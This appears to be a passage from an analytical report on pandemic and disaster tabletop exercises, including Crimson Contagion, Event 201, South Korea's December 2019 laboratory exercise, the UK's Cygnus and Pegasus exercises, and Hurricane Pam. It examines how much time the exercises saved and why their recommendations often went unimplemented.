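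An exercise can settle this kind of question with little effort. In the autumn of 2019, lawyers from both agencies could have written a short opinion on whether a pandemic qualified, and the White House could have agreed on a trigger for a declaration, such as the first confirmed spread between people in the United States. The CDC reported such a case on 30 January, six weeks before the president made the declaration. He might not have followed a trigger that early, but someone would then have had to explain why.

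HHS had recommended new policies that would let it direct the response and find the money for it. The White House instead gave the job to the agency that already had the staff, the procedures and the fund.

### Counting masks without buying them

In 2015, HHS estimated how many N95 masks, which filter out most airborne particles, health workers would need, and it returned to the estimate after Crimson Contagion. The figure ranged from 600 million to 3.5 billion, depending on whether the virus spread gradually or struck the whole country at once. Kadlec therefore had a rough idea of the quantity when he approached manufacturers in January. As he recalled, 3M made about 350 million N95 masks a year, of which only about 35 million were suitable for medical use. At that rate, the company would have needed about 17 years to meet even the low estimate, and Kadlec had to plead with it to sell him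 500,000 masks.

The exercise seems to have saved some time in identifying the mask shortage. HHS knew early that it was severely short of masks, and officials began looking at whether hospitals could use industrial masks. But hospitals still didn't get the masks they needed, because large purchases had to wait for the emergency money. Meanwhile, American companies kept selling masks to China into February. Kadlec said that this was partly deliberate, since officials hoped to help contain the virus there, and that HHS had no money to buy the masks itself.

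The exercise came too late to affect domestic manufacturing. A presidential order in September 2019 told HHS to estimate the cost of expanding vaccine production, but it concerned influenza, and an estimate does not add production capacity. Kadlec's office also arranged a meeting with the health industry about supply chains in early January 2020, which he called a good idea that came a little too late. The uncertainty over the Defense Production Act lasted until 18 March, when the president signed an order applying it to medical supplies. Resolving it earlier would have been of limited use, since the government needs a contract, and money to pay for it, before it can get priority over other buyers.

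The states' experience is harder to excuse. HHS had recommended a standard request form, a tracking system that states could see, and a published policy for deciding on their requests. The form and the policy needed no new law and very little money, and FEMA already had a form that HHS could copy. In mid-January, stockpile staff proposed a way to share out supplies according to where cases were occurring. Yet by the end of March, governors were complaining that they had to bid against one another, and against FEMA, for masks and ventilators. Whatever HHS had changed since August did not prevent this, although even perfect paperwork would not have fixed the shortage of masks.

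The federal government also flew in supplies from abroad through Project Airbridge. According to congressional staff, it delivered 937 million gloves but only 1.5 million N95 masks, or 0.25 per cent of the low estimate of the number health workers needed.

The data problem had a similar history. HHS set up a new platform, HHS Protect, that showed officials the supplies, staffing and COVID-19 beds in hospitals around the country. Kadlec found that staff could add a new kind of data within days, which had taken weeks with the CDC's older system. But the platform came after the outbreak had begun, and the need for such information during a crisis would have been obvious without an exercise.

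### A rehearsal for the wrong virus

Joseph Nimmich, a former deputy head of FEMA, made the strongest claim for the exercise's foresight. He told a Senate committee that it had identified and predicted almost all the problems of the early response (*Statement of RADM Joseph L. Nimmich*, 2021). He added that the findings "likely came too late to change the outcomes predicted". He had left FEMA in January 2017 and based his view on the report, conversations with FEMA leaders and later reviews.

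He is right about money, leadership and supplies, but "almost all" overstates the case. The influenza plans assumed that the country would have a working test, a stock of effective drugs and at least a candidate vaccine, and it had none of these for COVID-19. The CDC expected to produce a test in about two weeks, but the test failed. Containing the virus depended on finding infected people, so the delay in testing was among the most damaging of the early response. Players in August never faced that delay, because their scenario began with the virus already identified and mapped across the country.

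They also had no reason to think much about people who spread the disease without feeling ill. In January 2020, HHS adapted its influenza plan to cover two scenarios, a virus that behaved like influenza and one that behaved like SARS, the related disease that had spread in 2003. Officials then ran a tabletop for the White House task force in February. Neither scenario accounted for widespread infection without symptoms. Kadlec said the government learned of such infections from the Diamond Princess, a cruise ship quarantined in Japan, on which almost half the infected people had no symptoms. Airport temperature checks could not detect such people.

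Preparing for influenza may therefore have delayed officials in some ways as well as saving them time, since they had to discover which parts of their plan did not apply. Nimmich warned the senators about planning for the familiar. In the spring of 2005, planners in New Orleans ran an exercise about a very powerful hurricane but never considered that the levees might fail. Hurricane Katrina broke them a few months later. Crimson Contagion came closer to the real event, but it had the same weakness of preparing officials for a familiar threat.

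### How good is the case that it helped?

Officials in several states have said or implied that taking part was useful. In *How New Mexico Prepared for COVID-19* (2021), a podcast from CNA, a research organisation that works on emergency preparedness, two officials discussed how lessons from the exercise shaped the state's response. Government Technology reported that dozens of people from Connecticut's health department had taken part, many of whom were leading the state's response by March 2020. Having met the same problems and colleagues seven months earlier plausibly helped them work more smoothly, but this testimony, which resembles that from Manchester after the Arena bombing, includes no timings.

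Journalists were more critical. HuffPost, citing a New York Times investigation, reported that the Trump administration had done little about many of the lessons. That description is fair, but Gabriel's posting and the December meeting show that HHS acted on at least one.

Researchers could compare how soon the 12 participating states and the 38 others opened their emergency operations centres, ordered supplies or closed schools, but a simple comparison would be misleading. New York, Massachusetts and Connecticut took part and had severe early outbreaks, which would have pushed them to act quickly with or without the exercise. The first statewide stay-at-home order, on 19 March, is not evidence that the exercise helped, because it was issued by California, which did not take part.

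Preparation outside Crimson Contagion during the same period has a more direct link to a real operation. HHS had been working with Japan for about a year and a half on how to fly infected Americans home if an outbreak struck the Tokyo Olympics. The two governments had worked through this specific task with the people who would carry it out. They planned to rehearse in March 2020 by flying 40 actors from Osaka to Hawaii, but never held the exercise. In February, before the planned rehearsal, HHS had to bring back 321 Americans from the Diamond Princess, and Kadlec told the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis that the earlier work had prepared it for the job.

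## Event 201 and South Korea's exercise of December 2019

Two smaller tabletop exercises, both featuring a new coronavirus, took place even closer to the start of the outbreak than Crimson Contagion. Event 201 was held in New York on 18 October 2019, 74 days before health officials in Wuhan, China, announced a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases. Its players came from 15 organisations, and its hosts addressed the results to governments and companies everywhere. South Korea's disease control agency held the other exercise on 17 December, two weeks before the announcement. Its players included the people who would have to identify a new virus if one arrived, and within three weeks they were using something they had learned from the exercise.

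### A morning in New York

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security hosted Event 201 with the World Economic Forum and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation. Its *Event 201* page lists the 15 players, who included managers and executives from Marriott, Lufthansa, UPS and Johnson & Johnson; George Gao, the head of China's disease control agency; Stephen Redd, a deputy director of the American CDC; and Avril Haines, a former US deputy national security adviser. The session lasted three and a half hours and was livestreamed, with nearly 130 guests in the audience.

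According to Diplomatic Courier, the players formed an imaginary "Pandemic Emergency Board" and discussed four subjects in turn: medical countermeasures (vaccines, drugs and tests), trade and travel, finance, and communications. The organisers advanced the scenario with live briefings and pre-recorded news broadcasts. As in RAND's Day After exercises, the players' advice could not change the script.

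In the Event 201 scenario, a new coronavirus passes from bats to pigs to people on farms in Brazil. It resembles SARS, except that people with mild symptoms spread it more easily. It takes hold in the crowded districts of South American megacities, and air travellers carry it to Portugal, the United States and China. Cases double every week. Some countries control it at first, but it keeps coming back. An antiviral drug helps the sick but does little to slow the spread, and no vaccine can be ready in the first year. The scenario ends after 18 months, with 65 million people dead.

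### Seven recommendations, 91 days later

The hosts published their joint recommendations on 17 January 2020, according to Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2020). By then China had released the genome of the real virus and Thailand had reported a case. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared a global emergency 13 days later. The recommendations, and what their addressees had done by then or did soon afterwards, were as follows:

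1. Governments, international organisations and businesses should agree in advance how companies would help in a pandemic. The United States had no such arrangement for testing. The Japan Times (2020) reported that health officials relied, as usual, on kits from the CDC, some of them faulty, and that regulators approved no other tests until 29 February.
2. Industry, governments and international organisations should enlarge international stockpiles of vaccines and drugs. The WHO already had a "virtual" stockpile of influenza vaccine, made up of contracts with manufacturers. A bigger one could not have supplied a COVID-19 vaccine in early 2020, because none existed.
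3. Countries, international organisations and transport companies should keep travel and trade going. Two weeks later the US government restricted air travel with China, as Heritage Foundation's *The 2019 Coronavirus* recounts.
4. Governments should put more money into developing and manufacturing vaccines, drugs and tests. The White House asked Congress for emergency money 38 days later.
5. Business leaders should press governments to spend more on preparedness. The World Economic Forum already ran a project on epidemics with more than 100 participants, but the hosts named no result that would show whether business had followed the advice.
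6. The World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and other funders should make more money available in a pandemic and make it easier to use. A dedicated Pandemic Fund dates only from 30 June 2022, according to U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Unleashing the Potential of the Private Sector for the Pandemic Fund*, although lenders had other ways to help before then.
7. Governments and media companies should develop ways to counter false information before the next pandemic. The hosts could have used them within a week, when they had to answer questions about whether Event 201 had predicted the outbreak.

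There was hardly time to follow the advice, so this record doesn't show that anyone ignored it. Publishing in November would have added about two months, which might have been long enough for a government to sign agreements with a few manufacturers, but not to build an international stockpile. The hosts also set no deadlines. They suggested that the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, which tracks readiness for health emergencies, could monitor progress on the first recommendation, but they had no authority over the bodies they were addressing.

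Some of the advice had aims other than speed. Keeping travel open is meant to limit economic damage, and it can conflict with slowing a virus. According to *COVID-19 in South Korea*, some experts there thought the government should have banned entry from China early.

Eric Toner, who led the exercise team, told Contagion that the centre's exercises are "primarily educational tools". The organisers likewise distinguish Event 201 from exercises that test one organisation's procedures. As an educational tool, Event 201 would have saved time if it led players or viewers to act sooner in 2020, but there is little evidence on whether it did. In March 2020, Axios' *We should have seen the coronavirus coming* cited the exercise in arguing that the world had failed to use its chance to prepare. Scientists had warned of a pandemic for years, but most of those years came before Event 201.

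### A scenario mistaken for a plan

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security explained in its *Statement about nCoV and our pandemic exercise* (24 January 2020) that its exercise had not been a prediction and that it did not expect the new virus to kill 65 million people. Some people claimed that the pandemic had been planned and that Event 201 was a rehearsal for it.

That claim is false. Full Fact's *Event 201 didn’t predict the Covid-19 pandemic* (2020) points out that no similar outbreaks had followed earlier exercises of this kind. PolitiFact rejected the rapper Pitbull's version of the claim, and Science Feedback (2022) found no support for Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s argument that the exercise proved officials already knew about COVID-19. A coronavirus had been an obvious choice for a scenario since the SARS outbreak of 2003, and the South Korean team chose one too.

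### Laws and stockpiles, years later

An educational exercise might still save time much later, if a participant goes on to change a law or pay for a stockpile. Dark Winter, held in 2001, has had the longest time to produce such effects of the exercises the Johns Hopkins centre counts as its own. *Pandemic simulation exercise spotlights massive preparedness gap* (Pearce, 2019) recalls its scenario, in which terrorists set off a smallpox outbreak in American shopping malls. Eighteen years after the exercise, the US government signed its $2 billion contract for smallpox vaccine.

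The attacks of 11 September and the anthrax letters of autumn 2001 gave Congress ample reason to spend money on biological defence, even without an exercise like Dark Winter. Kim (2022), in *Biodefense and emergency use authorization*, says the anthrax letters led to the American law that lets regulators authorise unlicensed drugs, vaccines and tests in an emergency. Kim also cites the biodefence scholar Richard Danzig, who argues that US policy in this field changes only when an outside shock forces decision-makers to act. If Danzig is right, an exercise can at most supply ideas that politicians pick up after the shock, and it is hard to tell which of the ideas adopted after 2001 came from Dark Winter.

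A law written after one emergency can also fit the next one badly. Congress wrote the American law to get vaccines and drugs to people after an attack, whereas South Korea passed its equivalent after an outbreak in which it had struggled to expand testing. Both governments authorised their first COVID-19 test kit on 4 February 2020, but the American kit had a flawed component. Hospital laboratories might have filled the gap with their own tests, but the US emergency declaration subjected those tests to more scrutiny than usual. By mid-March South Korea had tested more than 290,000 people, while the United States had run about 60,000 tests for a population more than six times as large. The American law worked better for vaccines. Kim notes that the United States authorised them promptly, while South Korea did so only after a substantial delay.

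Clade X, held in Washington on 15 May 2018, was aimed more directly at national leaders. Ten prominent people from national security and public health played senior US officials in a day of simulated National Security Council meetings. The scenario ended in catastrophe even though the new pathogen was only moderately contagious and moderately lethal, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Clade X pandemic exercise highlights policies needed to prevent or reduce the* (2018).

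Members of Congress, including Ami Bera and Susan Brooks, later played a version of Clade X hosted by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Early in 2020 Bera chaired Congress's first hearing on the new coronavirus. According to a U.S. House of Representatives transcript, he told those present that the administration had declined to send anyone to brief them. The outbreak was reason enough for a hearing by then, though Clade X may have made Bera quicker to call it. A hearing also doesn't put any measure into force.

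International rules changed even more slowly. By September 2025, countries had adopted a Pandemic Agreement and amended the International Health Regulations, which govern how they report and respond to outbreaks. But The Independent Panel's *The power to lead for a safer world* (2025) still urged them to fill the remaining gaps. These changes followed a pandemic that had killed millions, so they are better evidence for Danzig's view than for the influence of tabletop exercises.

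### A rehearsal by the people who would run the tests

South Korea's exercise became widely known through Shin's Reuters report of March 2020, *South Korea's emergency exercise in December facilitated coronavirus testing, containment*, which drew on an undisclosed government document. The agency later published its own account, *2019 Tabletop Exercise for Laboratory Diagnosis and Analyses of Unknown Disease Outbreaks* (2020), which confirms the date and gives the number of participants as 22, including the head of the agency's infectious disease laboratories, department heads, field epidemiologists and laboratory analysts. A task force of microbiologists and virologists had spent about three months preparing the scenario.

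In the scenario, a Korean family of four returns from a tour of China and Hong Kong. Three of them fall ill, the father and grandfather die, and some of the father's colleagues and a nurse develop the same symptoms. Hospital tests find no cause. The participants worked through how to trace contacts, which samples to collect and which laboratory would run each test. In the script, technicians first rule out Ebola, influenza and many other infections. They then grow the virus in cells and read its genetic code, which is 97.1 per cent identical to that of a known coronavirus. The designers chose to have this result arrive 12 days after the first samples.

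Kim, Kang and colleagues report in *Early Laboratory Preparedness of the Korea Disease Control and Prevention Agency* that the exercise led the agency to recognise that it needed to develop a pan-coronavirus test. Such a test copies a stretch of genetic code that known coronaviruses share, so it should also detect a new one. Technicians then sequence the copied stretch to identify the virus.

On 3 January 2020, three days after Wuhan's announcement, the task force decided how to test suspected cases and added a pan-coronavirus test to its tests for known infections.

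| Date | Step in South Korea | Days from first case |
|---|---|---|
| 17 December 2019 | Tabletop exercise | 34 before |
| 3 January 2020 | Task force adds the pan-coronavirus test | 17 before |
| 7 January | Agency receives samples from the first suspected patient | 13 before |
| 20 January | Agency confirms the first case | 0 |
| 24 January | All 18 regional public laboratories can run the pan-coronavirus test | 4 |
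| 31 January | The same laboratories have a test specific to the new virus | 11 |
| 4 February | Regulators authorise the first commercial kit | 15 |
| 7 February | 47 medical institutions start testing | 18 |
| 9 March | 118 institutions can run about 20,000 tests a day | 49 |

South Korea therefore had a working test almost two weeks before its first confirmed case. The test was slow, requiring two separate assays over 24 hours, according to *Incidence of Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder after Coronavirus Disease*. But it detected the virus in samples taken on 19 January from a woman from Wuhan who had a fever at Incheon airport. The pan-coronavirus assay was positive, and the sequence matched the new virus exactly.

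### How many days the exercise saved

Lee Sang-won, one of the experts who led the exercise, told Reuters that it "helped us save much time" in developing tests and identifying cases. According to the agency's own papers, the task force had been developing the agency's diagnostic algorithm, the set order in which laboratories rule out known diseases, since 2018. This contradicts the version of the Reuters report in Taipei Times (2020), which suggests that the exercise produced the algorithm. The exercise is a more plausible cause of the pan-coronavirus test, though not the only one. Kim and colleagues say that the task force added the test partly because reports from China already pointed to a new coronavirus. Other scientists had published methods for such tests in 2008 and 2013, so the agency did not have to invent one.

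On 13 January the WHO shared a test specific to the new virus on its website, and by 31 January the Korean agency had an adapted version working in every regional laboratory. Without the exercise, the agency's central laboratory might have had this test ready by 19 January, when the first infected traveller arrived. In that case, the exercise saved no time on that patient. If the laboratory had needed until 31 January, the exercise saved about 11 days, which is a rough upper limit. The true figure is probably towards the lower end of this range, since staff with no other test would have hurried.

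Even a few days saved could have mattered. By 30 January laboratories had tested 500 people and confirmed seven cases, which let officials isolate those patients and trace their contacts. The exercise plausibly shortened diagnosis, one of the five parts of a response, by anywhere from zero days to a week and a half.

### What MERS had already changed

Most accounts attribute South Korea's rapid COVID-19 testing in 2020 to its 2015 outbreak of MERS, a severe disease caused by another coronavirus. A single traveller brought MERS into the country, where it infected 186 people and killed 38. Exemplars in Global Health and *Steering the Private Sector in COVID-19 Diagnostic Test Kit Development* both credit lessons from that outbreak.

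*Optimal Timing for Expanding Diagnostic Laboratories, South Korea* (Park, Kim and Lee, 2025) describes what went wrong with MERS testing in 2015. The agency ran every test itself until 30 May, well after the first case. Hospitals joined a week later, when case numbers were already falling, and had to use research-only products because regulators had approved no kits. After the outbreak, the government created a standing group of public and private experts and a system for authorising tests in an emergency. It also raised its budget for infectious diseases from about $59 million to $137 million in 2016, according to *COVID-19 Responses of South Korea as Hybrids of Governance Modes*.

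These reforms alone were not enough to produce the speed of 2020. South Korea first used the authorisation system in 2016, for the Zika virus, and took about 60 days to get private laboratories testing. For COVID-19 it took 10. Park and colleagues explain that officials could reuse the Zika procedures because the two tests worked on the same principle. Having done the same job in a real emergency made the response about 50 days faster, far more than the December exercise could have contributed. An exercise could provide similar practice, but it would have to include authorising kits and training hospitals, and neither appears in the agency's account of the tabletop.

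Officials also used their powers early. On 27 January, with only four known cases, they called representatives of more than 20 companies to a meeting at Seoul's railway station, asked for a test immediately and promised quick approval. Regulators authorised the first kit eight days later. They required less checking than usual before authorisation, and the government cross-checked results afterwards. When a large outbreak began in a church in the city of Daegu, hospitals and private laboratories already had authorised kits, and officials started testing about 9,000 church members on 20 February. Testing on this scale depended mainly on the authorisation system and the companies, so the Reuters report goes too far in saying that the exercise played a key role in slowing the epidemic.

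A researcher cannot fully separate the effect of the exercise from that of MERS, however, because without MERS there might have been no exercise. The team behind it formed in 2018 and wanted to improve the agency's genetic analysis after the agency was criticised for its response to MERS. MERS was also one reason the team rehearsed a coronavirus outbreak. *Experiences and Lessons Learned from COVID-19 Pandemic Management in South Korea* reports that the emergency operations centre the government set up after MERS also regularly runs outbreak simulations.

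### Who could act on the result

The contrast with Event 201 suggests that an exercise is most likely to save time when the people who find a gap can close it themselves. The Korean task force designed the exercise and belonged to the agency whose laboratories would run the new test. It needed no new law or agreement with another country, whereas Event 201's hosts needed many governments and companies to act. The fix probably also has to be within the organisation's existing powers and budget, since HHS ran Crimson Contagion and still could not close gaps that depended on Congress.

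Two cases cannot prove this, because the exercises differed in almost every other way. Event 201 aimed to educate leaders, while South Korea's exercise aimed to train laboratory staff. Adding a test to a laboratory's list is far easier than building an international stockpile, whoever is in charge. South Korea had recent experience of MERS and would probably have tested quickly without the exercise. The evidence that the exercise helped comes mainly from the agency that ran it.

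Lee called the match between the scenario and the real outbreak "blind luck". The task force had prepared for five kinds of unknown disease, including haemorrhagic fevers and neurological illnesses. If it had rehearsed a haemorrhagic fever that December, the same people might never have discussed a pan-coronavirus test, and Reuters would have had little reason to report on the exercise.

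## What happens to recommendations after an exercise

Most of the work that could make a real response faster starts after an exercise ends. Each fix needs an owner, money and a deadline, then someone else to check the work and a later exercise to test it. South Korea's laboratory staff had a fix 17 days after their exercise, but they didn't need help from any other department. A national government's fixes usually involve several departments and can take years. The United Kingdom has an unusually full record of how this process fails, because a public inquiry used its legal powers to obtain the documents.

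### The same gaps for fifteen years

*Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024) is the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report and covers the country's preparations, including pandemic exercises held between 2003 and 2018. Hallett, a retired judge, chairs the inquiry.

The best-known exercise, Cygnus, lasted three days in October 2016. More than 950 people took part, from 13 government departments, the health services, six prisons and eight local resilience forums (partnerships of local public services that plan for emergencies). They worked through four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis centre. The scenario was an influenza pandemic that would affect up to half the population and kill 200,000 to 400,000 people. Like Crimson Contagion, Cygnus began in the scenario's seventh week and so skipped the period in which a government might still contain a virus.

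The exercise produced 22 detailed lessons. Hospitals and social care could not expand enough to cope, and organisations had planned separately. Staff relied on their memories of the 2009 swine flu pandemic instead of consulting the written plans. The overall verdict was that the country's preparations were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic".

Eight months earlier, health officials had held Exercise Alice, a tabletop about a MERS outbreak in England. In the scenario, the outbreak grew from three patients to 50 confirmed cases with 650 possible contacts. Participants asked how South Korea had handled its own outbreak the year before and discussed using hotels to isolate people. The exercise produced 12 actions, including a plan to expand testing, a briefing paper on South Korea, and a comparison of the costs and benefits of quarantine and voluntary isolation.

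Several of these gaps were already old, and some came up again later.

| Gap | Exercises that raised it | Position when COVID-19 arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Contact tracing that could expand | Shipshape and Goliath (2003), Iris (2018) | Designed for small numbers in all four nations |
| Testing that could expand | Alice (2016) | Designed for small numbers in all four nations |
| Quarantine for large numbers | Alice (2016) | No system in any of the four nations |
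| Masks and other protective equipment | Shipshape (2003), Winter Willow (2007), Alice and Silver Swan (2016) | Stockpiles existed, but some places ran short |
| Capacity of social care | Shipshape (2003), Cygnus in Wales (2014), Cygnus (2016) | Plans for a surge unfinished |

Acting on every finding would still have left gaps in Britain's preparations. None of the exercises rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing or a lockdown, and Cygnus gave its players no chance to try to contain the virus. Carrying out all 22 of Cygnus's lessons would probably have improved care for the sick more than it sped up containment. Alice came closer to the measures Britain had to improvise in 2020, although its designers had in mind an outbreak of dozens of cases.

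### Actions without an owner

The Department of Health, which had commissioned Alice, was responsible for assigning the 12 actions but never did. Sir Christopher Wormald, the department's most senior official, told the Inquiry that staff had partly pursued some of them. Nobody finished the quarantine plan or the briefing paper on South Korea. The department had also begun to study how East Asian countries used quarantine, but by September 2016 it had paused that work to free staff for other tasks.

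A briefing paper is among the easiest corrective actions to complete. In September 2020 the department acknowledged that a fuller understanding of Asian countries' responses might have helped it start building testing systems earlier. No paper could have supplied the laws, laboratories and budgets that South Korea's speed depended on, but a minister who had read one would at least have had to decide whether Britain wanted them.

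### A deadline that slipped

In February 2017 Theresa May, then prime minister, told a ministerial committee that pandemic influenza was the greatest risk the country faced. The next month the government set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, which was responsible for acting on the recommendations from Cygnus. The Cabinet Office and the Department of Health ran the board jointly, and it was due to finish its work by early 2018.

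According to Hallett, nobody at the February meeting mentioned the exercise's central conclusion, that the country's plans were inadequate. Ministers agreed that officials should consider asking people in non-essential jobs to stay at home, plan for pandemics with different characteristics, and look at more radical ways of controlling transmission. The board's April 2017 work plan included none of these, although they were the ideas most relevant to slowing a new virus.

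Then the work ran short of staff. In August 2017 Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office's emergency planning unit, warned the national security adviser that the programme lacked resources. In April 2018, with the deadline slipping, two ministers promised a further update in early 2019. By then officials were moving to Operation Yellowhammer, the planning for leaving the European Union without a deal. The board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, and its next meeting after that was on 23 January 2020.

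In the three years and eight months to June 2020, the government carried out eight of the 22 lessons and left 14 incomplete. This count is a rough measure because it treats a set of draft regulations and the capacity of the whole care system as one item each. Hallett doubts that Yellowhammer was decisive, because the board was going to miss its deadline anyway.

The UK government did not revise its 2011 pandemic strategy on schedule, and the equivalent board in Wales appears to have decided to wait for the new version before doing anything. Northern Ireland paused its planning for surges in health and social care during 2019 and had not resumed it when the virus arrived. Scotland had completed 14 of the 22 recommendations, but the unfinished ones included fitting masks to staff and expanding social care.

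Oversight had stopped too, as the ministerial committee responsible for the readiness board did not meet after February 2017. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in July 2018, told the Inquiry that the board had reassured him because it seemed to be a structure with the resources to get the work done. A board that rarely meets may do harm if its existence persuades a minister that there is no need to ask about progress.

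### Organisations that never saw the results

People outside central government were responsible for much of the unfinished work. Only 8 of 42 local resilience forums took part in Cygnus. All of them were on the distribution list for its report, but the Local Government Association, which represents councils, obtained a copy only after another organisation went to court in 2020. In the autumn of 2022, the association learned through the Inquiry that Alice had taken place. Its chief executive said knowing about the possible importance of quarantine would have changed local planning.

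The Royal College of Nursing and private care home operators could not learn from the Cygnus report either. This was particularly damaging because one of its lessons concerned hospitals moving patients into care homes. The operators were best placed to say whether their homes could take these patients, and with the report they might have pressed ministers about it for three years.

Hallett plausibly suggests that wider publication might have prompted outsiders to comment and respond, but publication alone does not produce action. HHS shared its draft findings from Crimson Contagion with participants in October 2019, and most of the gaps were still open when COVID-19 arrived.

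### New deadlines and Exercise Pegasus

The Inquiry's remedy sets dates. UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* gives the full text:

- The four governments should hold a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, covering every stage from the first outbreak to repeated waves.
- After any civil emergency exercise, they should publish the findings within three months.
- Within six months, they should publish an action plan stating who will take which steps.
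- They should keep reports, action plans and emergency plans in one online archive open to everyone involved in emergency work.

National security is the only exception to publication. The action plan matters most for speed because it turns findings into corrective actions like those in FEMA's doctrine.

The UK government accepted the exercises more readily than the deadlines. The Cabinet Office's *UK Government UK COVID-19 Inquiry Response* (2025) sets out plans for a large national exercise every year from 2026 to 2030, covering a range of risks. But it says that publishing a report might take up to 12 months, because debriefing, evaluation and approval take time. COVID-19 reached the United States five months after the Crimson Contagion exercise, so a government could meet a 12-month limit and still have published nothing when the next emergency begins.

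Exercise Pegasus was the first test of these promises. Its three main days covered the emergence of a disease (18 September 2025), its containment (9 October) and the mitigation of its effects (30 October). Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 4th November 2025* (2025) records a minister's description of the scenario, in which a new enterovirus spreads from a fictional island. Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis. Pegasus corrected two faults of Cygnus by having players face the early weeks of an outbreak and a virus other than influenza.

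It was also much bigger. In the House of Lords debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 15th January 2026* (2026), Baroness Anderson, speaking for the government, said that each phase had mobilised 6,000 professionals. She said the exercise had also involved 2,000 members of the public and included focus groups and surveys. Baroness Finn, for the opposition, objected that separate days with weeks between them could not reproduce the exhaustion of a real pandemic. The breaks also gave participants time to catch up on work that a real outbreak would have left unfinished.

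On the Inquiry's timetable, a report on the three live phases of Pegasus was due by the end of January 2026 and an action plan by the end of April. In March, the government scheduled the full report for winter 2026. It can argue that Pegasus was not over, because it had planned a fourth phase, on recovery, for that summer. Even counting from the end of August, the three months allowed for the report would end in November, before winter.

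Some of the findings reached policy sooner. The UK government's *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* (2026), published on 25 March, drew on early results from Pegasus less than five months after the exercise's last live day. Officials had first aimed to publish it in autumn 2025. It replaced the 2011 strategy, whose revision was left unfinished after Cygnus, almost nine and a half years after that exercise. HEFMA's *Future pandemic preparedness stepped up in new strategy* reports that the new strategy is backed by about £1 billion of investment in health protection. Some of the improvements for England are due by 2030.

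Local funding is less certain. Lord Scriven told the House of Lords that local resilience forums now understood their roles better but lacked the funds to keep the staff they had trained for Pegasus. Baroness Anderson pointed to £460 million for health and hoped that any further funding questions would come after a new protocol had been tested. If the trained staff leave, the forums will lose much of what they gained from the exercise.

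The clarity about roles is recent. *Pandemic pandemonium*, an article in the local government magazine *The MJ*, describes feedback from 17 forums after Exercise Solaris, a tabletop held to prepare for Pegasus. Participants reported "widespread and repeated uncertainty" about decision-making that would hamper timely action. In 2004, players in a Scottish SARS exercise had also reported confusion about local and national responsibilities.

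### Who decides that a fix is finished

The UK government's public *UK Covid-19 Inquiry Implementation Dashboard* (2025) now counts how many of the Inquiry's recommendations are open and how many are closed, and the Cabinet Office's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations* (2025) announced a redesign on 27 November 2026. A dashboard makes recommendations harder to forget, but the government itself decides when to close them.

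By July 2025 the Cabinet Office had closed the recommendation on reporting to Parliament. The Inquiry had asked for reports at least every three years that set out the costs and benefits of accepting each risk, with a timetable for fixes. The Cabinet Office based the closure on a ministerial statement about risks and preparedness, which is made every year, more often than the Inquiry asked for. But its description of the statement does not mention a cost-benefit analysis.

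The Inquiry also wanted a permanent independent body, created by law, to assess preparedness. The government declined and chose panels of outside experts instead, which were to start work in April 2026 and publish their conclusions with an account of how officials had responded. These panels could be useful, although a later government can abolish them more easily than a body created by law.

In *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* (2026), the Scottish Government promises a "cold case" review, in which officials will recheck past debrief reports to make sure somebody has dealt with the issues. A similar review in 2018 might have found Alice's 12 unassigned actions.

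The House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?*, published on 16 November 2026, calls the country underprepared and says the government appears complacent. The committee counted dozens of committees, strategies and plans with "resilience" in their titles, most of them unconnected to one another. Only another pandemic exercise would thoroughly test the fixes made after Pegasus, and the Inquiry's three-year rule would require one by 2028.

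### American improvement plans

The United States has had a standard method for longer. FEMA's exercise doctrine puts corrective actions into an improvement plan, usually a table listing each action's owner, contact person, starting date and deadline. Each organisation then tracks its own actions. The doctrine is guidance, so it sets no penalty for missed dates.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has repeatedly found weak tracking of corrective actions. In *National Preparedness* (2009), it reported that state participants and the White House's Homeland Security Council had not systematically tracked whether anyone had carried out the corrective actions from exercises, so FEMA could not be confident that the exercises had improved preparedness. In 2020, GAO found that FEMA had completed after-action reviews for only 29 per cent of real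 disasters since January 2017 and had no formal system for tracking the resulting corrective actions nationwide.

GAO's *Biodefense* (2021) found that federal agencies had held many exercises on biological threats but had no joint process for comparing the results, identifying the causes of repeated failures and recommending fixes that required several agencies to act together. An agency can track its own recommendations perfectly and still leave these shared problems unresolved. HHS and FEMA, for example, disputed which of them would lead in a pandemic, and neither could settle it alone.

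### Hurricane Pam and an unfinished plan

In July 2004, 13 months before Hurricane Katrina, FEMA and Louisiana brought about 300 officials together in Baton Rouge to plan for a fictional hurricane called Pam. In the scenario, the slow storm pushed water over the levees and flooded New Orleans. More than a million people evacuated, and the storm destroyed over half a million buildings. The officials were there to write plans as well as discuss the disaster, so the exercise came closer to fixing problems than most tabletops do.

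The Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Hurricane Katrina: A Nation Still Unprepared* (2006) describes how a shortage of money delayed follow-up workshops, which were still taking place in the summer of 2005. Officials had a draft plan by January of that year, but it was still incomplete when Katrina struck on 29 August.

Assigning a task to an agency does not ensure that it gets done. Planners knew that many people in New Orleans had no car, and in April 2005 Louisiana's transport department accepted responsibility, under the state's emergency plan, for arranging evacuation transport. It had made no preparations by the time Hurricane Katrina struck. The department's head had doubted that it was the right agency for the job, and nobody with authority over the department checked whether it was preparing.

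Even so, Louisiana officials told congressional investigators that the planning had helped them, for example in setting up temporary medical sites for evacuees. It is hard to say how much time this saved.

### Why lessons lapse

For *Lessons We Don't Learn* (2006), Amy Donahue and Robert Tuohy drew on reports about major American disasters and the views of experienced emergency managers. They found that uncoordinated leadership, poor communications, weak planning, too few resources and bad public relations kept recurring. They argue that "lessons learned" is usually the wrong name for what these reports contain, because writing a lesson down is an early step and an organisation has learned it only when its people behave differently.

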